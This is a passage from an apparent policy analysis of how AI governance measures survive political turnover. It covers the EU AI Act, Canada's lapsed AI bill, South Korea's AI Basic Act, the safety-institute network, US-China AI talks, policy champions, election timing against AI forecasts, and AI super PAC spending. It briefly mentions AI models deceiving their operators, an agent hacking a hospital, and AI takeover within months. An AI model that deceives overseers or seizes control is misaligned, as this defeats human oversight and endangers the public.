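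The delay did not affect the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which matter most for advanced AI. The Commission gained the power to enforce those rules, including by fining developers, on 2 August 2026 as planned. Lawmakers had written that date into the Act in 2024. To move it, the Commission would have had to propose an amendment, and both Parliament and the member states' governments would have had to agree in time. The powers therefore began without further action, whereas inaction in the American case meant that the unfinished reporting rule never became final.

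Legal form is only part of the explanation. The Commission was willing to reopen the Act over the high-risk rules, but it chose not to ask for a delay to its own powers over general-purpose models. Officials may have seen those models as the more serious danger, and they may also have noticed that few of the companies affected were European.

### Canada and South Korea: one crisis each

Canada and South Korea both lost a leader while AI legislation was before parliament. Canada lost the legislation too.

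Justin Trudeau's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. It would have put duties on companies whose systems could have a high impact on people. On 6 January 2025 Trudeau, under pressure from his own party, announced that he would resign, and the governor general prorogued Parliament at his request. Prorogation ends a session, and bills that have not passed normally lapse.

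Turnover thus determined when the bill died, but it does not explain why the bill had already spent two and a half years in Parliament, or why the next government did not revive it. Critics had complained from the start that the government had consulted too few people and left too much to later regulations. Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, came from the same party and won an election in April 2025. His government could have brought the bill back, but his AI minister, Evan Solomon, preferred to focus on the technology's economic benefits. By then the United States had given up regulation at home and was imposing tariffs on Canada, which made a new burden on Canadian business harder to defend.

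Canada's AI safety institute survived the same change of prime minister. Trudeau's government had launched it in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and it did not depend on the bill passing. The bill would have benefited more from an earlier start than from a different form.

In South Korea, President Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly impeached him on 14 December. On 26 December it passed the AI Basic Act with support from both main parties. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, Lee Jae-myung won the presidency in June, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026, as originally scheduled. Its safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the threshold used in Biden's revoked executive order.

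The Korean parliament could finish the law because it kept sitting. In a presidential system, the legislature has its own mandate and can keep working during a president's political crisis. Canada has a parliamentary system, and Prime Minister Trudeau's political crisis led to the closure of Parliament.

Still, the Act's survival is limited evidence of its durability, because it has not yet faced a president who opposed it. Lee's Democratic Party already held a majority in the Assembly that passed it, so the election brought in people who had voted for the law. The Act also includes substantial support for the AI industry, which appealed to both parties. Even so, the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines, which are capped at only 30 million won (about $20,000).

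### The institutes keep meeting

In Seoul, ten countries and the EU had said they intended to link their AI safety institutes. Institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, about two weeks after Trump's election. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) promised to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and to "suggest solutions" that would reduce harm.

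A year later, the members met in San Diego and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade publication MLex noted the removal of "safety" in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). Britain became the network's coordinator.

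No official account says that the United States asked for the name change, but it is reasonable to suspect that it did. The US institute had dropped "safety" from its own name six months earlier, and a group for measuring AI was easier for it to belong to than a group for making AI safe. But Britain had dropped the word even earlier, so the pressure may not have come from the United States alone.

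The network still had ten members in July 2026. By the end of that month, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Britain had all changed their head of government since its launch, so the network has lasted through political change better than most AI governance efforts. Its members had also met again in Seoul and published a document on good practice in testing models, which the AI Security Institute describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

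The network probably lasted because it required little of politicians. Having scientists compare testing methods costs little, does not bind any government to act on the results, and produces something that officials with very different aims can use. An administration worried about Chinese models needs reliable tests as much as one worried about loss of control. This narrower focus means the members now have less to do with "solutions". Even if they agree on how to measure whether a model can deceive its operators, they have no agreed next step if a model turns out to do it very well.

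### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was narrow and included no way to check compliance, but both governments put it in their published accounts of the meeting.

Trump's return to office seemed to close this channel. In his Paris speech, Vance warned other countries against working on AI with "authoritarian regimes". As late as the summer of 2026, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* described the United States and China as moving further apart.

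*The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Xi spent three days at the White House in September 2026 and that AI was one of the subjects. The United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The incident channel could be useful fairly quickly. For example, if an AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers from an American data centre, Chinese officials would have someone to ask whether it was an attack or an accident.

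Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he didn't describe any. The Chinese account of the meeting is worded differently, saying that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed to always involve humans in military decisions made with AI. That would be the most important of the three points, and it goes well beyond the 2024 nuclear commitment. But no written statement released after the talks included it, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

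A change of leaders cannot explain why the US and China reopened the channel, because Trump, Vance and Xi were all in office both when it seemed closed and when it reopened. One possible explanation is that the summer's AI break-ins had made accidents a practical concern for any government that uses computers. Another is that the two countries were also negotiating over trade, and a dialogue on AI is easy to announce at a friendly summit. Concern about accidents better explains the incident channel, while the wish for something to announce better explains the vague guardrails.

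The understanding on military AI has no written text, so Trump's successor could abandon it without formally revoking anything. A successor who wanted to keep it would first have to ask the Chinese government what it thought it had agreed to.

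## How much do AI governance initiatives depend on individual champions?

One well-placed politician or official can start an AI governance initiative within months. When an initiative fades, people often blame that person's departure, sometimes correctly. It is hard to tell how much the person mattered, though, because the initiatives that faded after a champion left usually also lacked money, a finished legal text or other supporters.

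### How a champion gets an initiative started

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of the US federal government. He described three largely independent streams of activity. In the problem stream, people argue over what deserves the government's attention. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often for years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream includes elections, changes of administration and the public mood. Major change becomes possible when the three streams come together in a short "window of opportunity".

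Kingdon called the people who join the streams policy entrepreneurs, whether they work inside or outside government. He defined them, in a passage quoted in i2Insights' *A primer on policy entrepreneurs* (2017), as people who spend their own time, energy, reputation and sometimes money because they expect to benefit later. A policy champion is a politician or official whose personal effort sustains an initiative. Champions can do things that an outside campaigner can't, such as bringing company executives together, finding money in an existing budget and keeping a busy government interested.

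A proposal usually has to exist before policymakers turn their attention to a problem. Cairney (2018) explains in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that policymakers have to ignore most problems, and that once they turn to one, it is too late to design a workable solution. Successful policy entrepreneurs therefore keep a solution ready and look for a problem to attach it to.

Britain in 2023 fits this account well. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and then public warnings from leading researchers supplied the problem. Specialists had already proposed that governments build their own capacity to test and monitor AI. The politics came from Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, who wanted Britain to lead on AI safety. He met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, announced a summit in June, and put the technology investor Ian Hogarth in charge of a £100 million taskforce.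 By November, without a new law, he had hosted the summit and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

A champion can move this fast by using existing powers and favours. But the next minister can move the money back, staff on loan can return to their employers, and a company that cooperated to please a prime minister has no obligation to cooperate with his successor. Officials who treated the subject as urgent because their boss cared about it may stop.

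If a champion has a 30% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that they are still there after four years is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. With a second champion who has the same odds and leaves independently of the first, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.76², or about 42%. Two ministers in the same cabinet don't leave independently, though, because one election can remove both. A second champion in the opposition party or the civil service would therefore usually add more protection than a second minister.

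### What happened after champions left

| Champion | Initiative | Left office | What else supported it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak, British prime minister | AI Safety Institute | July 2024 | Staff, annual funding, Labour's backing | Renamed; still tests models |
| Rishi Sunak | £1.3 billion of computing projects | July 2024 | Researchers' demand, but no secured budget | Labour shelved them in August 2024, then revived the largest |
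| Gina Raimondo, US commerce secretary | US AI Safety Institute | January 2025 | NIST staff, company agreements, security officials' interest | Renamed twice; still tests models |
| Gina Raimondo | Permanent rule on reporting large training runs | January 2025 | A published draft | Never finished |
| Thierry Breton, EU commissioner | AI Act | September 2024 | A law in force and staff to apply it | Rules for general-purpose models took effect on time |
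| Didier Reynders, EU commissioner | Proposed law on AI liability | November 2024 | A draft and a supporter in Parliament | The Commission withdrew it |

Sunak's two initiatives make a useful comparison because both lost him as their champion on the same day. His government had planned to fund the institute every year for the rest of the decade, and Labour had talked of giving it a basis in law. The other initiative comprised an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh and £500 million of computing power for AI researchers. Labour ministers shelved both computing projects within a month of taking office, saying that the Conservatives had promised the money without budgeting for it. In June 2025 they revived the Edinburgh supercomputer with up to £750 million. Sunak's departure may have exposed the project to delay, but others evidently wanted it too.

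Some of Sunak's advisers also stayed on. Hogarth remained the institute's chair. Matt Clifford, who had helped prepare the summit, wrote the new government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. The plan was mostly about economic growth, though it recommended continued support for the institute. Advisers who stay can preserve contacts and knowledge, but they work for someone with different priorities.

Raimondo announced the American institute and helped launch the international network of institutes, while her department drafted the reporting rule. Her successor, Howard Lutnick, inherited a team of testers already at work, whom he could use for his own purposes, and an unfinished rule that his party disliked. The institute survived partly because Lutnick became its new sponsor, though he wanted different things from it.

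Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, helped lead the work on Biden's Executive Order 14110. He and Biden left on the same day, so we can't separate the effect of losing the adviser from that of losing the president. But losing the president probably mattered more. The order would probably have stayed in force if Buchanan had resigned in mid-2024, and he could hardly have saved it even if he had kept his job under Trump.

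In Europe, Breton resigned on 16 September 2024, about six weeks after the AI Act came into force. Margrethe Vestager, who had presented the original proposal with him, left the Commission that autumn. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, had already left it at the June elections. The Act lost three of its best-known backers in about six months, but the Commission still gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on schedule in August 2026.

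The liability proposal is an imperfect contrast because it still had a champion when the Commission announced its withdrawal, about ten weeks after Reynders left. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, objected, but he could not stop the Commission from withdrawing its own proposal. A champion who lacks power over the relevant decision may not be able to do much.

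Scott Wiener, a California state senator, is a useful check on all these cases because he stayed in office. He wrote SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, and SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later. The second bill concentrated on transparency and dropped much of what companies had disliked in the first. By the time Newsom signed it, an expert group he had convened had also recommended transparency rules. Anthropic endorsed the bill too. There might have been no second bill without Wiener's persistence, but his persistence can't explain why Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second.

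### Changing champions in the Trump White House

Trump chose the investor David Sacks as his AI and cryptocurrency "czar" in December 2024. Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024) describes him as a prominent Silicon Valley fundraiser for Trump who was close to the incoming vice president, JD Vance. He was expected to connect Trump, Congress and the agencies. Much of his influence therefore came from people who trusted him, and he could keep it after giving up the title.

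David Sacks gave up his post as AI and crypto czar in March 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, reports that he had reached the 130-day limit for a special government employee, a type of temporary official. He became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, and two months after leaving the post he helped keep the government's tests of new AI models voluntary. A planner who assumed his influence had ended in March would have misjudged the argument over the order on testing.

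Sriram Krishnan, who had shaped the administration's AI action plan, was the next to leave. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* that he would step down at the end of June to start an outside institution for AI policy.

By then a larger group was sharing the work, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*:

- Lutnick had reportedly been out of favour, but his export controls on Anthropic's models put him back at the centre of AI policy.
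- Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not oversee AI testing, yet Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's safety to him.
- Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, listened to Bessent's worries about what Anthropic's Mythos could do to the financial sector, and helped to reopen contact with the company.
- Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council carried on the work of Sacks and Krishnan, including the campaign to override state AI laws.

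The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. Influence could shift between them without anyone leaving government, so a list of appointments may not show a change of champion.

The campaign against state laws continued after Sacks and Krishnan stepped back. It helped that Baasch had already worked on it with them. Model testing also continued through several changes of leadership at the testing body. In October, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Bessent and Wiles privately encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, were wary of slowing the companies down.

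In September Trump promised to appoint a new AI czar. Gold (*New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, 2026) interpreted this as an attempt to repair the industry's bad publicity, and saw little reason to think an adviser would succeed. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities and on how the government handles disclosures of security breaches, according to Riley (*Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, 2026). The group's charter includes planning for AI-enabled threats while "preventing overregulation". Michael is one of its three vice chairs, and Sacks is an outside adviser.

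Clayton also runs the intelligence agencies, so he has less time for AI than a full-time adviser would, but more staff and authority. His task force was to report to Trump and Wiles. On 6 November, three days after the midterm elections, Trump announced that Wiles was moving to a different role (Phillips, 2026, *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role*). Stephen Miller, another close Trump aide, replaced her as chief of staff in what Barmann (2026, *Susie Wiles, First-Ever Female Chief of Staff at the White House*) calls the first big White House shake-up after the midterms. The task force had formally adopted its charter only about three weeks before the announcement.

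The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes Wiles as the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for the eight months before she left the post, a period that began at about the time Sacks lost his title. But Axios had written in June that she was not typically involved in day-to-day AI policy. Her role may have grown over the summer, or she may have coordinated the agencies without handling the details. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) raise a similar difficulty with Kingdon's theory, which does not specify in advance which actors matter. Accounts based on unnamed officials can easily disagree about who matters, and planners should be wary of building a strategy around whoever currently gets the credit.

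### Was it the person or the circumstances?

Kingdon judged policy entrepreneurs very or somewhat important in 15 of his 23 case studies, and unimportant in only three. But a champion is easy to find once an initiative has succeeded. Many energetic people push ideas that fail, and researchers never write case studies of most of them. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues also note in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* that researchers often turn to individuals to explain whatever structural factors have not explained, which means they can mistake any gap in their analysis for a champion's influence.

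Kingdon compared policy entrepreneurs in Washington to "surfers waiting for the big wave". Cairney takes this to mean that circumstances explain more than skill, at least in a large political system. Later studies suggest that individuals can have more influence in smaller countries and in regional governments. Wiener's two bills fit that finding loosely, because California is a regional government but a large one.

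Events, instead of individual champions, could plausibly explain the American shift in 2026. Mythos's hacking ability gave Bessent, Wiles and Cairncross a reason to act at about the same time, and if one of them had been absent, another official would probably have raised the alarm. Institutions better explain why the EU's AI Act survived, because the Commission was legally required to apply it whoever the commissioner was. Interest groups help explain why American testing continued, since the companies and the security agencies both found it useful. Individuals seem to matter more for the speed and form of an initiative. ChatGPT would have worried any British prime minister, but a different one might not have called a summit or built a testing body within six months.

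The best evidence would come from a champion who left for reasons unrelated to the policy while everything else stayed the same. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found such cases among national leaders. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), they studied 57 who died in office from natural causes or accidents. Economic growth changed after the deaths of autocrats, but they found no clear effect in democracies. Economic growth is very different from AI policy, but the result supports the idea that individuals matter most where few rules constrain them. An adviser with a president's trust and no statute to follow is in a rather similar position.

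Sacks's exit comes close to this kind of test because a limit on working days ended his appointment, but it fails because he kept advising Trump. Wiles's move is better in one respect, since the president and his party stayed in the White House. If the model reviews continue under Miller and Clayton delivers his report in early February 2027, that will count against the view that the reviews depended on Wiles. If the reviews lapse, the evidence will be harder to interpret, because Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in the same week as her move.

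If an initiative had already stalled or begun losing budget or staff before its champion left, the departure probably did not start the decline. Canada's AI bill, for example, had been stuck in Parliament for two and a half years before Justin Trudeau announced his resignation. Researchers could also reduce hindsight bias by recording at the start whom they consider the champion and what they expect to happen if that person leaves.

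### Signs that an initiative depends on one person

A planner can check for dependence while the champion is still in office.

- **One sponsor.** Nobody else of comparable rank would defend the initiative at a meeting the champion missed. A deputy who already does the work, as Baasch did, is some protection.
- **No line in the budget.** The money comes from a minister's discretion or another programme's leftovers, or exists only in a press release, as with Sunak's computing projects.
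- **No supporter in the other main party.** The reporting rule had this problem, and the American testing body did not.
- **No career official in charge.** If political appointees hold all the senior posts, one election or dismissal can remove everyone who knows how the work is done.

These warning signs are not equally important. The US institute showed two of them in its first year, but its support in both parties mattered more. A budget line would have helped it hire, but would not have replaced that support.

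Clayton's task force looks more exposed to turnover. He and all three vice chairs are political appointees, and one of the two people it reported to has changed jobs. Turnover may not matter much for a group that has to produce a single report, but the recommendations will need an agency willing to carry them out after the task force has finished. The proposed Manchester Compact also depends heavily on one politician, Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who announced it himself and will chair the cabinet committee on AI. Britain's AI Security Institute gives him experienced staff who have already worked for two of his predecessors, but they can't negotiate a treaty unless the government wants one.

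Outside groups can reduce this dependence with fairly little effort by briefing a champion's deputy and likely successors while the champion is still powerful, even though the extra meetings seem unnecessary then. A new minister is more likely to keep a programme that someone has already explained to them.

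## What do election dates mean for strategy if advanced AI may arrive soon?

A champion can leave at any time, but planners know the dates of most national elections years in advance. They can compare those dates with the time it takes to adopt a measure and with forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. The forecasts differ by about twenty years, so people draw opposite conclusions from the same election dates.

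### The calendar to 2029

| Date | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2026 | US midterm elections | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |
| January 2027 | New Congress sits | Democrats lead the committees; Trump keeps his veto |
| Spring 2027 | French presidential election | Macron cannot stand for a third consecutive term |
| 7 November 2028 | US presidential and congressional elections | Trump cannot stand again |
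| 20 January 2029 | US inauguration | The new president can revoke executive orders the same day |
| June 2029 | European Parliament elections | A new Commission follows |
| By August 2029 | British general election | The prime minister can call it earlier |

The midterm result will probably change the oversight of AI policy before it changes the law. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) points out that a bill will almost certainly need Trump's support, because he can veto it. Just before the vote, he said he would become "Mr. Veto", but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals". Democratic committee chairs, however, can question officials without his consent, for example about whether the White House has altered the findings of the federal AI testing body. The two parties also have to agree on 12 spending bills every year, which gives Democrats some influence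 over that body's budget.

The American, European and British votes all fall between November 2028 and August 2029, unless Britain votes early. Supporting similar measures in Washington, Brussels and London is reasonable insurance against a single bad election, since one government could continue if another lost interest, but all three governments could change within about nine months. France votes earlier, and its next president will have a say in EU laws through the council of national governments.

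### Counting back from the inauguration

| Measure | Usual time | If work starts in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Weeks or months to draft, then immediate | In force in early 2027 |
| US agency rule | About a year | Final in early 2028 |
| US statute | No usual time, but it must pass within one two-year Congress | Law by January 2029, or it lapses |
| EU law | The AI Act took three years and three months from proposal to entry into force | In force in spring 2030 |

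These times cover only measures that succeed. The Commerce Department had almost 15 months to turn Biden's reporting requirement into a permanent rule and did not finish.

A federal rule also needs to be final well before the inauguration, because a new Congress can use a fast-track procedure to overturn rules that agencies completed in roughly the last five months of the previous Congress. To avoid this, an agency would have to finish a rule by about July 2028, and so start by about July 2027.

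A law can take effect long after it is adopted. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later. A new EU law on the same timetable would not become enforceable until after the current Parliament's term ends. American states can move faster. California's SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it.

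### When might advanced AI arrive?

Forecasters mean different things by advanced AI, so a planner has to compare their definitions as well as their dates.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
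| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI): a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it comes before 2100 |

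*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) gives two forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Both assume that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose. The update's main new evidence came from METR, an independent evaluator, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused most of the acceleration. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date forward from 2031.

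The panel's figures come from LEAP's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). LEAP is a regular survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. If it does, the experts' median forecast is a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039. The overall chance of AGI by 2039 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%.

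Definitions explain only part of the gap. The AI Futures Project expects an AI that dominates top experts about twenty years before LEAP expects a less capable one that beats the 90th percentile. But LEAP's definition is stricter on price and availability, so it would exclude a system that a company kept to itself. LEAP also asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI existed, which could be a while after the system appeared.

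Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be too slow. In the LEAP survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 an AI model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On 8 May, METR estimated the figure for Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The survey closed after that estimate, but about six months before METR's report on Anthropic.

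The early forecasts are unstable. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he and his colleagues thought 2027 likely. METR would not have been surprised if the true acceleration at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Forecasts can change by a year or more while an agency drafts a rule, so a planner who changed strategy after every update might never finish anything.

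### How many futures can a measure cover?

Suppose measure A takes effect in early 2027 and the next president revokes it in January 2029, while measure B takes effect in 2029 and lasts. Assume also that advanced AI arrives on a single date, and that a measure covers a future if it is in force on that date. If *p* is the chance that AI arrives before the inauguration, A covers at most *p* of the possible futures and B covers at most 1 − *p*. A may cover slightly less than *p* because AI could arrive before A takes effect.

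B also has to become law. If there is a 50% chance that nobody ever enacts it, its coverage halves:

| Chance of arrival before 20 January 2029 | Measure A | Measure B, if certain to pass | Measure B, with a 50% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% |

The two measures cover equal shares when *p* = *q*(1 − *p*), or *p* = *q* ÷ (1 + *q*), where *p* is the chance of early arrival and *q* is the chance that B passes. If B is certain to pass, A covers more once the chance of early arrival exceeds 50%. That threshold falls to 33% if B has a 50% chance of passing, and to 20% if B has a 25% chance.

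The AI Futures Project's forecast fits the 60% row, since it gives a 35–65% chance of expert-dominating AI before 2028, more than a year before the inauguration. Even 10% looks high for the LEAP experts, because their forecast implies only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

Short timelines do not automatically favour A, because the current government might refuse to adopt it. If A has only a 30% chance of adoption, its coverage in the 60% row falls to 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%, slightly less than B's 20%. A planner therefore needs to estimate both when AI will arrive and how willing this government is to adopt A.

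A measure that slows AI development also changes the arrival odds used to choose it. Suppose A is a slowdown, and it delays AI past January 2029 in a third of the futures where AI would otherwise have arrived earlier. The chance that A is in force when AI arrives then falls from 60% to 40%, even though A did what its supporters wanted. In the 20% of futures where A caused that delay, AI arrives under the next president, after A has ended, so anyone who wants to slow AI down now also needs a plan for 2029.

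The weakest part of the example is its assumption of a single date. If AI takes over most AI research in 2027, the next president will still have to decide what companies may do with much stronger systems in 2029. A would cover the start of that period and B would cover the rest. The calculation also measures only whether a rule is in force, not how much good it does.

### Work with this government, or prepare for the next?

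People who expect advanced AI soonest have the clearest reason to work with current officeholders. Lifland and colleagues call for an immediate pause or substantial slowdown in advanced AI development, ideally across the whole industry and followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers, and they expect such an AI before the next president takes office. Their group, the AI Futures Project, published proposals for regulating American developers in August 2026, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

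Paul Christiano, who was head of AI safety at the federal testing body in July 2026, has reached a similar conclusion. He thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The main objection to working with the present government is that it may offer very little. In 2026 Trump chose voluntary testing and an accord he called morally binding, and companies can ignore both. Close cooperation could also tie AI safety to an unpopular president, whose approval NPR put below 40% at the time of the midterms. Supporters of a pause can answer that these drawbacks matter little if the alternative is no safeguard at all when the technology arrives. That answer is strong if advanced AI arrives in 2027, but much weaker if it arrives in 2040.

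The case for building towards the next government depends on expecting advanced AI to arrive later or expecting little from the current government. The Asterisk essay on AI policy that can "fail gracefully" comes close to making this case. Many of its proposals could start now, but it says the most ambitious one will probably need a Democratic president, who could take office in January 2029 at the earliest.

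NPR expects much of the Democrats' agenda on living costs to serve as campaign material for 2028, because Trump can block it. An AI bill could also serve as campaign material. If legislators held hearings on it in 2027 and Trump vetoed it, the next Congress would have a tested text to start from.

A planner who simply waits for the next election is betting that advanced AI will arrive late and that the winner will support regulating it. The next president could be a Republican who dislikes AI regulation or a Democrat who cares more about other things. Planners can also prepare instead of only waiting. Drafting a law and training people to carry it out costs far less than a national campaign, and a government that changes its mind early could use that work too.

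### Trying to change who governs

Some people would rather influence elections than adapt to their results. If advanced AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, the 2026 midterms were the last national US elections that could affect who is in office when it arrives, because the winners of the 2028 elections don't take office until January 2029.

Two networks of super PACs led the effort. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. These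 details come from *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), which puts AI super PACs' total spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

Public First also depends on a company with a commercial interest in the rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit, on condition that the money not go to elections. Opponents could still present the network as one AI company's campaign against another, which would make it a less convincing advocate for safety.

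The largest fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, was running. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Sledge puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all the primaries.

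Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who won the nomination and had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had opposed Bores and may have helped to defeat him, but its aims went beyond one seat. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry-backed super PACs wanted to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules. Other legislators may have noticed that Bores's bill hurt him politically, even though the winner held similar views. Bores thought the money had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue, according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

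The networks spent much less in the autumn. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge's sources attribute this to the public's growing dislike of the industry, particularly its data centres. Leading the Future had the money to spend more. According to Bot Mutiny, it had spent $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October and had most recently reported $34 million in cash. It ended the election with just over $20 million.

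Its most expensive competitive race was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the election.

### Did the money matter?

A super PAC can easily inflate its win rate by backing candidates who are already likely to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods the AI networks copied. A spokesman said that Fairshake had supported the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already favoured, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, or 56%. Leading the Future also spent in many safe seats, so its overall win rate would be an equally poor measure of its influence.

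Competitive races are more informative, and crypto and AI super PACs did badly in them. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted 12 that news organisations had called by 4 November, and the side the PACs supported lost nine. The PACs had spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. However, most of the money spent on losing sides came from the crypto industry, including $64 million in Ohio's Senate race alone, so these totals are weak evidence about AI spending in particular.

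We also can't tell from a list of defeats what would have happened without the money. The candidates might have lost by more. Democrats also had a very good year, taking seven Senate seats from Republicans, so any group that supported Republicans in close races was likely to lose most of them. Other large donors did badly that night too. *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026) covers the defeat of Elon Musk's preferred candidate in Texas and of two billionaires who ran for office themselves.

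The safety-minded side also had weak results. Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it had lost the most expensive race it entered. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

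AI probably affected some results more through data centres than through advertising. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that voters' anger over data centres shaped key races and helped Democrats win. The clearest evidence comes from local ballot measures on data centres, since those votes weren't about a candidate or party. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 measures. But the places that hold such votes tend to be those where people already object, and NPR found that living costs and perceived corruption defined the national campaign.

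People who vote against a data centre do not necessarily want AI models to be tested. Some may worry about advanced AI, but others want lower electricity bills or a quieter neighbourhood. A politician could satisfy this second group by moving the data centre to another county.

### The danger of a partisan cause

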